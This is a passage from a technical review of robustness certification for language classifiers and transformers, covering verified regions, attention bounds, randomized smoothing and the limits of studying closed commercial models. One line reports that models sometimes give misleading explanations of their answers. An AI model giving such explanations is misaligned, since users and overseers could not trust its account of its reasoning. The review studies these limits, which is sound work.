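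Some of the fragility could also come from the probes, which had around 10 million parameters and learned only from unaltered sentences. The authors acknowledge that powerful probes can overfit, and they released results for simpler, linear probes with their code.

They hypothesise that the grammar that probes find is a fit between fixed sentences and their syntax trees, which fails when words change, whereas people parse the altered sentences without trouble. They also found that counter-fitted GloVe vectors, which had made the 2019 certificates easier to obtain, did worse than ordinary GloVe on every grammatical task and were just as brittle.

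### Boxes around sentences instead of balls

One response to the mismatch between balls and language is to give up on proof and measure behaviour on real sentences. Casadio and colleagues, a team led from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, instead prove robustness over a different kind of region. They build each region from rewritten versions of a sentence, then check how many other sentences it contains.

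Their main example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when someone asks. People can ask this in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?". The dataset has 6,800 questions, 3,400 of which count as asking about identity. A second dataset has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries, for chatbots that may need to avoid giving medical advice. In both cases the team verified a small classifier that could check questions before they reach a language model and give sensitive ones a fixed reply.

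The method uses a ready-made language model to embed whole sentences rather than individual words. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", the team generates six variants by changes such as deleting, repeating or reordering words. The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the original and its six variants. Repeating this for every identity question gives 3,400 boxes. Other sets of boxes use spelling errors or paraphrases written by a language model.

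The tightest convex shape around the points would be better than a box, but it takes too much computation. The computation grows with the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions. For seven points in 30 dimensions, the input size of the team's baseline classifier, that is 7^15, or nearly five trillion. The team instead rotates the coordinates to fit the data. If three variants lie at (0, 0), (1, 1.1) and (2, 2), an upright box around them has an area of 4. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along the line of points, reduces the area to 0.2. A box with less empty space is less likely to contain a sentence of the other class.

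### Three figures to report together

Casadio and colleagues judge a set of regions by three numbers. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier proves the label is constant. Generalisability is the share of newly generated variants that fall inside the regions. Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

A comparison of ordinary cubes shows why verifiability alone is a misleading measure. The verifier could prove up to 99.6% of cubes with half-width 0.005, but these contained the fewest variants and, as the team notes, perhaps no sentence except the original. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of the new variants, but the verifier could prove at most about 5% of these cubes. This matches the 2020 figures, which suggested that regions containing hardly any sentences are the easiest to verify.

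The boxes built from variants did better, mainly because more of them could be verified. They contained up to 47.67% of the new variants, about as many as the wide cubes. For an ordinarily trained classifier, the incomplete verifier ERAN verified up to 50.09% of the boxes, and Marabou, the complete verifier that the Oxford group had used for its explanations, verified up to 66.83%.

The team also trained classifiers on the worst point an attack could find inside each box, which raised verifiability to as much as 83.48% on the medical queries and 45.87% on the identity questions. Adding the variants to the training data, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska had done to try to instil semantic robustness, lowered verifiability.

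In a later experiment with more varied paraphrases, the best classifier's verified boxes contained 70.6% of the medical variants but only 21.65% of the identity variants, which are rewordings of "are you a robot?" Questions that someone phrases from scratch may fall inside the boxes less often, because the test variants were rewordings of the training sentences around which the team built the boxes.

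### Whether the variants keep their meaning

The quality of a box depends on the variants that define it, so the team had two annotators judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One found that 88% of the alterations kept the right label, and the other 85%. Their agreement on individual pairs was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Both rated "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person" as close in meaning to its original but as needing a different label.

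These results also bear on the Oxford proposal. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska assume an oracle that always knows the right label, but in this study two people often disagreed about the label on questions much simpler than judging sarcasm. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, and the authors call for the study to be repeated.

Embedding error was rare. At most 0.09% of the boxes contained a sentence of the wrong class. That is about three of the 3,400 boxes for identity questions, where the misplaced sentences included a variant of "Are you a chump?". None of the boxes for medical queries contained one. The team could only count errors among the sentences it tried, so this doesn't prove that the other boxes are free of them.

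The team chose variants that should keep the same label. For medical queries they left out negation, because "no pain when straightening knee" may need a different label from the original. Negation was the clearest example in *The King is Naked* of a change that a classifier should detect. The method could still handle negation, since Casadio and colleagues assign a class to each region separately. One could build a box around the negated versions of a positive review and use the verifier to prove that the classifier labels everything in it negative. This would certify one application of a linguistic rule, but neither group reports trying it.

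### What the proof adds to running the classifier

The proof gives assurance before deployment that every question whose embedding lands in a box will be handled correctly. It doesn't improve the answer to a new question, which the system must embed and can then run through the classifier. Nobody can list the questions the proof covers, because an embedding can't be run backwards from a vector to a sentence. The share of variants inside the boxes is an estimate of how useful that assurance is.

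The certificate also covers only part of the system. The verified network has two layers and takes as input a vector that a much larger language model produces from the sentence. If that model maps a question about identity to a vector outside the box, the proof about the box still holds but doesn't apply to the question. Casadio and colleagues say that the best verifiers handle tens of millions of parameters, while even the basic version of BERT has about 110 million. They doubt that verifiers will ever catch up, so they propose verifying a small filter in front of the language model.

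## 2020 to 2026: certificates for transformer models

Since 2020, when the Oxford group left the attention mechanism to future work, researchers have tried to certify transformers themselves rather than a filter in front of them. Some bound the numbers inside the network, as CNN-Cert does for convolutional networks, but this has worked only for small transformers. Others derive a guarantee using only the network's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text.

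### What attention does

A transformer layer turns each word's vector into three vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update a word's vector, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word in the text, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get one score per word. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The updated vector is the weighted average of all the value vectors.

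A transformer's queries and keys both come from the text, so if the words may change, a verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, both when queries multiply keys and when the attention weights multiply the values. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first verification method for these networks. They also point to the difficulty that each output depends on every word. A verifier that traces bounds backwards through attention must therefore keep track of every pair of positions.

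### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Suppose a query coordinate q lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a key coordinate k between 1.5 and 2.5. Multiplying the endpoints gives 0.75, 1.25, 2.25 and 3.75, so by interval arithmetic, qk lies between 0.75 and 3.75.

Shi and colleagues enclose the product between two tilted planes, as POPQORN does for LSTM gates, but they replace its slow search with a formula. Neither q − 0.5 nor k − 1.5 can be negative, so (q − 0.5)(k − 1.5) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives the lower plane:

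qk ≥ 1.5q + 0.5k − 0.75.

In the same way, (q − 0.5)(2.5 − k) ≥ 0 gives the upper plane:

qk ≤ 2.5q + 0.5k − 1.25.

The planes help when q and k depend on the same word. Let one coordinate of that word shift by t, between −0.5 and 0.5, with q = 1 + t and k = 2 − t. The true product is 2 + t − t², which runs from 1.25 to 2.25. The lower plane becomes 1.75 + t, whose minimum is also 1.25. The upper plane becomes 2.25 + 2t, whose maximum is 3.25. This is better than the 3.75 from intervals but still 1 above the true maximum.

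Another valid upper plane, qk ≤ 1.5q + 1.5k − 2.25, gives exactly 2.25 here. On average over the box, the two upper planes are equally far from the product, so neither is better in general. Shi and colleagues always use the first, so their bounds can be looser than necessary.

### Softmax

Softmax computes a weight by dividing the exponential of a word's score by the sum of all the exponentials. Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials with straight lines, add them up, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply each exponential by that reciprocal. Each weight therefore involves one more product of uncertain numbers.

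Bounding the weights separately also ignores that they add up to 1. Suppose a word attends to two words whose value is 5, and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Separate bounds allow an output anywhere from 3 to 7, although any weighted average of 5 and 5 is 5. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) fixes this by taking the weight whose interval is widest and replacing it with 1 minus the sum of the others. In the example, if w is the remaining weight, the output becomes 5w + 5(1 − w), which is exactly 5.

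Other researchers have tightened the bounds on individual attention weights. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reports much more precise results on digit classifiers with attention, and further gains on a transformer trained on film-review sentences. The problem remains open, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is devoted to it.

### Looseness that grows with depth

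Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or three layers on Yelp reviews. They let one word's vector vary and computed the L2 radius within which the label provably stays the same. They got an upper bound by trying every word in the vocabulary and recording the distance to the nearest one that flipped the label. The table gives averages over ten test reviews of at most 32 words.

| Layers | Accuracy | Nearest word that flips the label | Certified by intervals | Certified by planes and lines |
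|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 1.005 | 0.00031 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 1.103 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 91.6% | 1.090 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 |

The distance to the nearest damaging word barely changes with depth, so the deeper networks do not seem more fragile. The certified radii still shrink, because each layer loosens the bounds. The radii from interval bounds shrink by a factor of about 1,400 with the second layer and 300 with the third. The linear method certifies 48% of the upper bound with one layer and 7% with three, though on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank it still certifies 29% with three.

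The networks were small, with 256 hidden units and four attention heads, and Shi and colleagues also simplified one normalisation step to tighten the bounds. They tested changes to one or two words. They left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

Tracing bounds backwards through every layer took 140 to 180 seconds, even on smaller models. Shi and colleagues cut this to about 25 seconds by tracing bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest, which gave almost the same bounds.

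They also tested whether a small radius marks an important word, an idea the Oxford group had illustrated with two examples. They used the Treebank's human sentiment ratings for single words to measure how far each word was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified radii averaged 0.57 and those with the largest averaged 0.01. When they picked words by the size of the network's gradient instead, the words ranked most important averaged 0.47 and those ranked least important averaged 0.40. The certified radius was much better at identifying words that don't matter, at least if emotional wording is a fair measure of importance.

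### Letting every word change

Later work replaced the planes with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the example above, q = 1 + 0.5e and k = 2 − 0.5e, with the same unknown e in both. Their sum is exactly 3, whereas intervals would allow anything from 2 to 4. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, ranks intervals, zonotopes and polytopes in increasing order of precision.

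The product is 2 + 0.5e − 0.25e². A zonotope cannot represent a squared term, so the verifier replaces 0.25e², which lies between 0 and 0.25, with 0.125 plus 0.125 times a new unknown. This gives bounds of 1.25 and 2.5, close to the true range of 1.25 to 2.25. Each such step adds an unknown, and a deep network needs many steps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the polynomial terms instead, which makes the query-key product exact in models such as BERT-tiny, where no normalisation comes directly before the product.

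A group at ETH Zurich first applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), at the Technical University of Munich, write in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* that this work certified longer sentences in which every word may change at once. They used zonotopes themselves to certify fairness. They turned census records into sentences and trained transformers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A sentence gets a fairness certificate if replacing its gendered words provably cannot change the prediction.

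The method has three steps.

1. Train the embedding so that pairs such as "man" and "woman" lie close together, then freeze it.
2. Find the largest L-infinity radius ε within which all the words of a sentence can move without changing the prediction, by repeated calls to the verifier.
3. Compare ε with the greatest distance from "male" or "female" to any of its 50 nearest neighbours, which was 0.0003. If ε is at least as large, the sentence is certified.

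The fairness score is the share of 50 sentences that get a certificate.

| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Certified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Income | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

Chen and colleagues write that the drop from 90% to 12% may mean that the deeper model is unfair or only that it is harder to verify. Direct testing could often settle the question, because a computer can run every version of a sentence with one gendered word (51 versions under their rule) or three (132,651).

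The embedding also explains much of the 90%. If "male" and "female" differ by at most 0.0003 in any coordinate, the model can barely distinguish them. This resembles the shared vector for all synonyms that Jia and colleagues had considered in 2019. Accuracy was 82% to 83% without gendered words and 88% with them, and Chen and colleagues conclude that gender can be a legitimate factor in the prediction. But for the 90% of sentences with a certificate, swapping the gendered words cannot change the 8-block model's answer, so the gain probably comes from something else that the removed words conveyed.

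For toxic comments, a certificate is meant to show that a filter still catches an insult after someone replaces it with another. The list of toxic terms includes "gay", whose neighbours in the embedding include insults. A certificate for a neutral sentence containing that word would prove that the filter gives it the same label as the insulting version. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska had described the same problem with "good" and "bad". Chen and colleagues also hope to catch deliberate misspellings. But their vocabulary contains word fragments, so a misspelled word may split into several pieces and make the sentence too long for the certificate to cover.

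The paper describes its 50 sentences both as held-out data and as a random selection from the training set, so it is unclear whether the scores apply to new sentences.

Of the recent work that certifies labels, this shows most clearly how large a transformer the internal approach can handle. The bounds were useful at eight blocks and mostly failed at ten. Chen and colleagues excluded BERT as intractable. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* extends its methods to pretrained models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but it certifies attention patterns, not labels. Even on BERT-tiny, its bounds over a ball of radius 0.002 were too loose to distinguish one attention head from another, though its bounds over regions built from paraphrases did distinguish them. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as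 still at "a very early stage".

### Reading words in photographs

The Oxford group's own certificates for transformers came from a different task, reading text in photographs, such as shop signs or number plates. Shao and Kwiatkowska at Oxford developed them with Fesser at Harvard. Each certificate proves that the model still reads the same word when every pixel value may change by up to ε. Because the changes are made to the pixels themselves, this setting has no embedding gap.

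The output is a sequence of characters, which complicates the proof. One of their models predicts a character or blank for each narrow frame, then merges repeated letters and deletes blanks, so that "-ff-l-yy--" becomes "fly". A frame's prediction can therefore change without changing the word. For each frame, the algorithm lists the candidates that could score highest under some permitted change. If any frame has more than three candidates, one of them must alter the word, so certification fails. Otherwise, the algorithm checks every combination of candidates.

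Shao and colleagues compared two LSTM-based models, with about 500,000 parameters each, and a five-layer Vision Transformer with about 700,000. For each model, they took the first 200 images it read correctly in each of six collections. The table shows the share of these images certified, averaged over the collections.

| Model | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
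| LSTM, merging repeats | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | 49 |
| LSTM with attention | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | 92 |
| Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 14 |

The transformer was the fastest to certify and performed best at the largest ε. An LSTM produces a word step by step, so longer words need deeper computations, which have looser bounds. The share certified for the LSTM fell sharply for words of more than nine letters. The transformer predicts all the letters in parallel, and although attention is hard to bound, a long chain of LSTM steps can be harder.

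All these models had been trained against attacks, which raised the certified share but lowered accuracy. The standard pretrained version of the transformer was too large for the method.

Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses and suggest approximate diagnostic methods for the rest. Their survey also covers methods that work backwards from an output to the inputs that produce it. These methods can prove quantitative properties, for example that at least 95% of a region's volume keeps the label. For text, the embedding gap would make such a percentage hard to interpret.

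### A guarantee from a vote

Randomized smoothing, first developed for images, builds a new classifier g from any classifier f without analyzing the network's internals. To label a text, g runs f on many randomly altered copies and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the text cannot alter the result.

*CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words from a text at random, each with the same probability. A simple version of the argument shows how the vote becomes a proof. Suppose each word is deleted with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces one word of a review. If the same positions are deleted from the original and the attacked review, the replaced word is gone in 90% of cases, so the two copies are identical and f gives them the same label. The share of votes for a label can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two reviews.

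If the attacker replaces r words, all r replacements disappear with probability 0.9^r, so the winning label's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r. With two labels, that label must keep more than half the votes, so it needs a share above 1.5 − 0.9^r on the original review.

| Words changed | Chance that the copies match | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
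| 3 | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 91.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 96.9% |

Seven changes would require more than 100%, so no certificate is possible. The same reasoning applies to inserted and deleted words, since the copies match whenever all the affected words disappear. The certificate can therefore include texts of different lengths, unlike the epsilon-balls of 2020.

Computing the exact share is impractical because a 20-word review has about a million possible copies, so the method estimates it from a sample. Suppose 850 of 1,000 sampled copies are classified as positive. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, the true share is at least 85% minus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of sampled copies and α is the accepted chance of error. With α at 0.01%, the true share is at least 78.2%, which certifies the prediction against any three word changes.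 With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to replace three words in the review.

The raw 85% would have been enough to certify four changes. With the same bound, certifying the fourth would take about 124,000 copies if the share stayed at 85%. Sharper bounds would require fewer copies.

### What the vote certifies

The guarantee applies to g, so it does not protect someone who runs f once on the text. It also assumes that g votes over all possible copies, and a vote over a sample can give a different result. In the example, the positive share on an attacked review could be as low as 51.1%, in which case a new vote of 1,000 copies would be wrong almost one time in four. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore needs to sample enough copies of the attacked text as well.

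Heavy deletion also makes f's task harder, especially for short reviews. At 90% deletion, a 20-word review keeps two words on average, and 12% of its copies are empty. f gives every empty copy the same label. If that label is wrong for the review, the correct label can get at most 88% of the vote, so no more than four changes can be certified.

A certificate for every possible edit also covers inserting "not", which should often change the label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's objection to epsilon-balls therefore applies here too.

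Ye and colleagues replace words with random synonyms instead of deleting them. Their guarantee covers only swaps from a list that excludes "not". The vote margin needed depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. If a word and its substitute each have ten equally likely replacements and share eight of them, the randomized copies of the two texts can match 80% of the time, and certifying against one swap requires more than 70% of the vote. *Text-CRS* (2023) gives separate certificates for four kinds of word-level change, including synonym substitution.

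### Very large models

Smoothing uses only the model's answers, so it can be applied to models of any size. Ye and colleagues claimed to be the first to achieve certified accuracy of practical value on a model as large as BERT. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the approach to large language models used as classifiers, masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. Smoothing is limited by the quality of the model's answers on altered text and by the number of runs it needs, since using a thousand altered copies to assign one label takes a thousand runs.

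Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that a smoothed model can be no better than the original model's average performance on altered inputs. Some methods improve accuracy by having the language model repair the damaged text first, but they still require many runs. Zhou and colleagues add that smoothing applies mostly to classification, so bounds on generated text need other tools.

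Zhou and colleagues' own certificates avoid the repeated runs. They bound how far a random change, such as a typo or a new prompt format, is likely to move a model's scores. The certificates cover three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, which are the largest in this line of work with a stated certificate. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability over random changes, so an attacker could still search for a rare change that does damage.

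Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, also estimate a probability instead of proving robustness. Katz helped build Reluplex, and the three consider formal verification impractical for models with billions of parameters. They generate up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by swapping in words with similar vectors, and record the model's confidence in its second-ranked output for each version. They assume that these values follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and use it to estimate how often the second-ranked output would come first.

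On small networks, the estimates were within 1% of an exact count of the failures. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method did not finish within 24 hours, while the estimates took less than 16 minutes. For language models there is no exact count to compare with, so the estimate assumes that the normal distribution also fits the rare cases in which the label changes.

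## 2023: language models offered only as a service

All the methods described so far, except the vote over altered copies, need some access to the network or its scores. By 2023 the strongest language models were commercial products that people could use only through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. The companies kept the weights and training data private. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) examines what outsiders can still establish about such models. It is a survey and an argument, with no experiments of its own.

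The nine authors were Emanuele La Malfa, Aleksandar Petrov, Simon Frieder, Christoph Weinhuber, Ryan Burnell, Raza Nazar, Anthony Cohn, Nigel Shadbolt and Michael Wooldridge. Seven of them worked at Oxford. Kwiatkowska was not an author, but the paper is linked to her group through La Malfa, who was first author on the papers on the safe radius and on robust explanations. She supervised his doctoral thesis, *On robustness for natural language processing* (2023). The preprint appeared in September 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in August 2024.

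La Malfa and colleagues argue that the most capable models, which also carry the most risk, have become the hardest to study. They sort the difficulties into accessibility, replicability, reliability and trustworthiness.

### Accessibility

Someone who downloads a model can inspect it, change it and run it on their own hardware. In 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters could run at full precision on one graphics processor with 28 gigabytes of memory. A customer of a service can't inspect, change or run the model themselves, and must usually accept a licence that lets the company keep prompts and train on them. The service's web page and API may also run different models, so test results for one may not hold for the other.

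Price is a further barrier. Services charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and split text in some languages into many more tokens than the same text in English. La Malfa and colleagues report that the same service can cost up to fifteen times as much in some languages as in English. They believe that paid services are more likely to widen inequality than to reduce it, and they call for research to measure the gap.

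### Replicability, and randomness at temperature zero

An experiment is replicable if the same data and the same algorithm give the same result. (The journal version calls this reproducibility.) Companies update online software continuously, so a customer may get a new model on the same web page without any announcement, and products built on the service change too. Nobody could later repeat measurements of GPT-3.5 from April and May 2023 on the same version, because OpenAI removed GPT-3.5-legacy on 11 May.

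Randomness can also change a model's answers, even when the model stays the same. A language model scores every possible next token, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. Suppose two tokens score 2.0 and 1.9. The model picks the first 52% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

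Users reported that the outputs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied even at temperature zero. One known cause of such variation is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time, but if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8 and then 1,001. Graphics processors split long sums among parallel units, and the order of addition can change from run to run. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. For GPT-4, La Malfa and colleagues also cite a blog post by Sherman Chann, who attributed the variation to a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network.

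### Why stored answers do not prove a change

La Malfa and colleagues reject comparing hashes of a model's answers as an unsound way to check whether a company has replaced the model. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and almost any edit to the text changes it. To run the check, a user would send a fixed list of prompts, store the hashes of the answers, and compare them with the hashes of later answers. La Malfa and colleagues reject the check because it can miss a replacement or report one that didn't happen.

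Matching hashes don't show that the model is the same, because two different models can give the same answer, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Randomness can also make one model give different answers to the same question. If a model independently repeats each of 20 stored answers exactly with probability 95%, the chance that all 20 match is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The check would then report a replacement 64% of the time when the model had not been replaced.

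Longer answers would make models easier to tell apart, but Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that requests allowing longer outputs generally give less repeatable responses. A sound test therefore has to compare the distributions of answers statistically.

### Reliability: test questions the model has already seen

Reliability, in the paper's sense, means being able to measure how well a model does on tasks it has not simply memorised. Developers train models on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, which includes many standard tests and their answers. If the training data included a test, the model's score on it overstates its ability. La Malfa and colleagues call this data contamination in the preprint of their paper and dataset contamination in the journal version. Their example is a separate 2023 preprint, which suggested that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed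 very well on exams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other researchers found signs of contamination, among other problems, and that preprint has since been taken down.

Searching the training data for strings of words from the test takes a lot of computation and misses reworded questions. Keeping plain-text tests off the web helps only partly, since a model with a browser and a code interpreter could unpack a compressed copy. Even if the exact test never leaked, a model that has read hundreds of addition worksheets has probably seen the sums in a new one.

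User contamination happens when a researcher sends new test questions to the service and the company trains the next version on them. The licence terms in the paper's table let every listed company train on prompts. Most let customers refuse, but those for three products did not. OpenAI has excluded API prompts from training by default since 1 March 2023, but not prompts typed into its web page. The paper gives no measured case of a test spoiled in this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

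The same lack of access to training data undermines claims that large models show emergent abilities, meaning skills their training did not teach directly. Nobody outside the company can check whether the data contained similar tasks. Searching for similar tasks would be far harder than searching for copies, and La Malfa and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

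### Trustworthiness: an explanation is one more output

A decision tree classifies a review by a series of tests, such as whether the review contains "really good". If it wrongly classifies a negative review as positive, one can follow the branches to find the phrase responsible, because the explanation is the same rule the tree used to classify the review.

A language model can also explain its answer on request, but it does so by continuing the conversation, including the review and its own verdict, with text that reads like a reason. It generates this text the same way as any other reply. La Malfa and colleagues call such an explanation a conditioned prompt and conclude that there is no basis to trust it. They show an exchange from September 2023 in which GPT-4 classified a review and gave sound reasons, but nothing guaranteed that those reasons had determined the label. Asking the model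 to reason step by step before it answers improves its scores, but other researchers had found that this still helps when the reasoning in the prompt contains logical errors, and that models sometimes give misleading explanations.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because an outsider can test an explanation through the API alone. If the model's explanation is that "dreadful" decided the label, sampling as Anchors does gives statistical evidence on whether that word suffices. The API can't provide the proof that comes with the optimal robust explanations of 2021, since a verifier needs the weights.

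La Malfa and colleagues want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they include causes sufficient for the output, and stable under small changes to the prompt. Citing the 2021 paper, they say that certificates of optimality and robustness "do not scale beyond small-scale models", and they recommend approximate methods and probabilistic guarantees instead. So for large models, nobody could have computed these certificates even with the weights that closed access withholds.

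### What each certificate needs, and what a service supplies

La Malfa and colleagues don't go through the earlier certificates one by one, so the comparison below is this report's own. It sets what each method requires against what OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, document for their services in late 2026.

| Method | Weights | Word vectors | Fixed version | Repeatable answers | Probabilities |
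|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the safe radius, robust explanations, bounds through transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Computed from the weights |
| Training against intervals (2019) | Yes, and control of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Computed from the weights |
| Upper bound on the safe radius by word search | No | Yes, to measure distance | Yes | Yes | Yes, to guide the search |
| Boxes around sentences | Only the filter's | Only the sentence model's | Yes, of both | Yes, of both | No |
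| Estimated failure rate over altered sentences | No | Yes, to choose words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vote over randomly shortened copies | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A typical commercial service | No | No | Until retirement | Not guaranteed | For some models |

A customer could still put a certified filter of the kind Casadio and colleagues propose in front of a closed model, but the certificate would not cover the model's answers.

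The vote is the only method that certifies the closed model's own labels, and it also works when the model's answers vary randomly. In the earlier example with 90% deletion, one changed word could shift the vote by at most 10 points. When that word is deleted, the copies of the original and attacked reviews are identical. The model may still label them differently, but each label has the same probability for both, so the 10-point limit holds for the expected share of votes.

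A change of model is a different matter. Suppose that a label wins a share p of the votes and that the provider later sends a fraction ρ of requests to another model, which in the worst case always gives the wrong label. On the attacked review, the right label then keeps a share of at least

(1 − ρ)(p − 0.1),

which must exceed one half. Without substitution, p has to exceed 60%. With ρ at 10%, it has to exceed 65.6%. A user can build in this reserve only if some limit on ρ is known, and if the provider replaces the model outright, nothing remains of the certificate.

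### The paper's proposals and their drawbacks

La Malfa and colleagues propose a registry of models and datasets. A researcher could check whether a model's training data contains a test question without seeing the data, and a developer could check incoming prompts against registered tests and leave any matches out of training. A database of sentence vectors could find near copies. The registry works only if companies join it, and it can't determine whether two differently worded questions ask the same thing. Searching for a question also reveals it. Sending a hash instead would avoid that, but a hash finds only exact copies.

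The proposed longer access to old versions would let others repeat experiments. But newer versions fix weaknesses, including some that allow jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its makers tried to prevent. Malicious users could still exploit those weaknesses in an old version left online. Companies could limit access to vetted people, but that would narrow the range of people able to audit the model. Old versions also cost money to run and earn little.

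Regression tests put the same questions to a service at intervals and track the scores, without needing the company's cooperation. La Malfa and colleagues call them the most viable option, though a costly one. They estimate that running one large published evaluation of many models would have cost about $18,250, excluding labour, at the prices of a cheap 2023 model. The tests detect changes only in what they measure, and if a service trains on prompts, repeating the questions risks user contamination. Companies could instead run registered tests after each update, but the public would have to trust their reports.

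Another proposal is that companies publish a hash of all the model's parameters and a log of every update, so that researchers can say which version gave an answer. Hashing the parameters avoids the problem with hashing answers, because the parameters are not random. Customers still couldn't check that the model that replied was the one with the published hash. Further proposals are that companies offer a fully repeatable mode and that journals discourage research on models that can't meet basic standards of reproducibility.

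The journal version adds a request that providers return scores and internal states with each answer. Scores would supply the probabilities that two rows of the table require. Internal states would help less with certificates, because the state for one text doesn't show what happens for nearby texts. Bounding the model's behavior on those texts still requires its weights.

### Why companies keep their models closed

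La Malfa and colleagues give competition as the main reason companies don't publish their models. Publishing a model would bring its maker publicity and help from outside programmers, but a rival with more computers could use the model to overtake its maker. Repeatable answers carry a similar risk, since rivals might train imitations on them. Some researchers had trained competitive imitations of commercial models from their outputs alone, while others found that the imitations only appeared to close the gap, and La Malfa and colleagues don't settle the dispute. In the journal version, they add that a repeatable mode might make certain attacks on a model's architecture easier.

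Companies also withdraw models to free computing capacity. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of public access as the reason for retiring models.

### Retirement by late 2026

Companies now announce model retirements in advance, as the paper asked. Unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timeline, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months' for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks' for previews. It plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after releasing the August 2025 version, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months after the notice. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

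In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, stopped taking requests on 5 August 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they use for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. As an exception, it still offers Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API.

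A year or so of access is short for research. The paper by La Malfa and colleagues took eleven months to go from preprint to journal, so a study of a new model may be published when the model is about to be withdrawn. Replacements are soon superseded too. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to users of GPT-5, but according to endoflife.date, which tracks software lifespans, GPT-6.1 Sol appeared on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later. A certificate obtained by voting would need new samples for every version.

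### Less control over the output

Access to token probabilities has shrunk. Most leading models now reason, generating a long working text before the answer. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum notes that none of the company's reasoning models has supplied token probabilities, starting with the first, o1-preview. Models that allow reasoning to be switched off may still supply them, but not dependably. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted them as a confidence score for classification labels got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. These are customers' reports, not official specifications. OpenAI states that reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models probably supply no probabilities at all.

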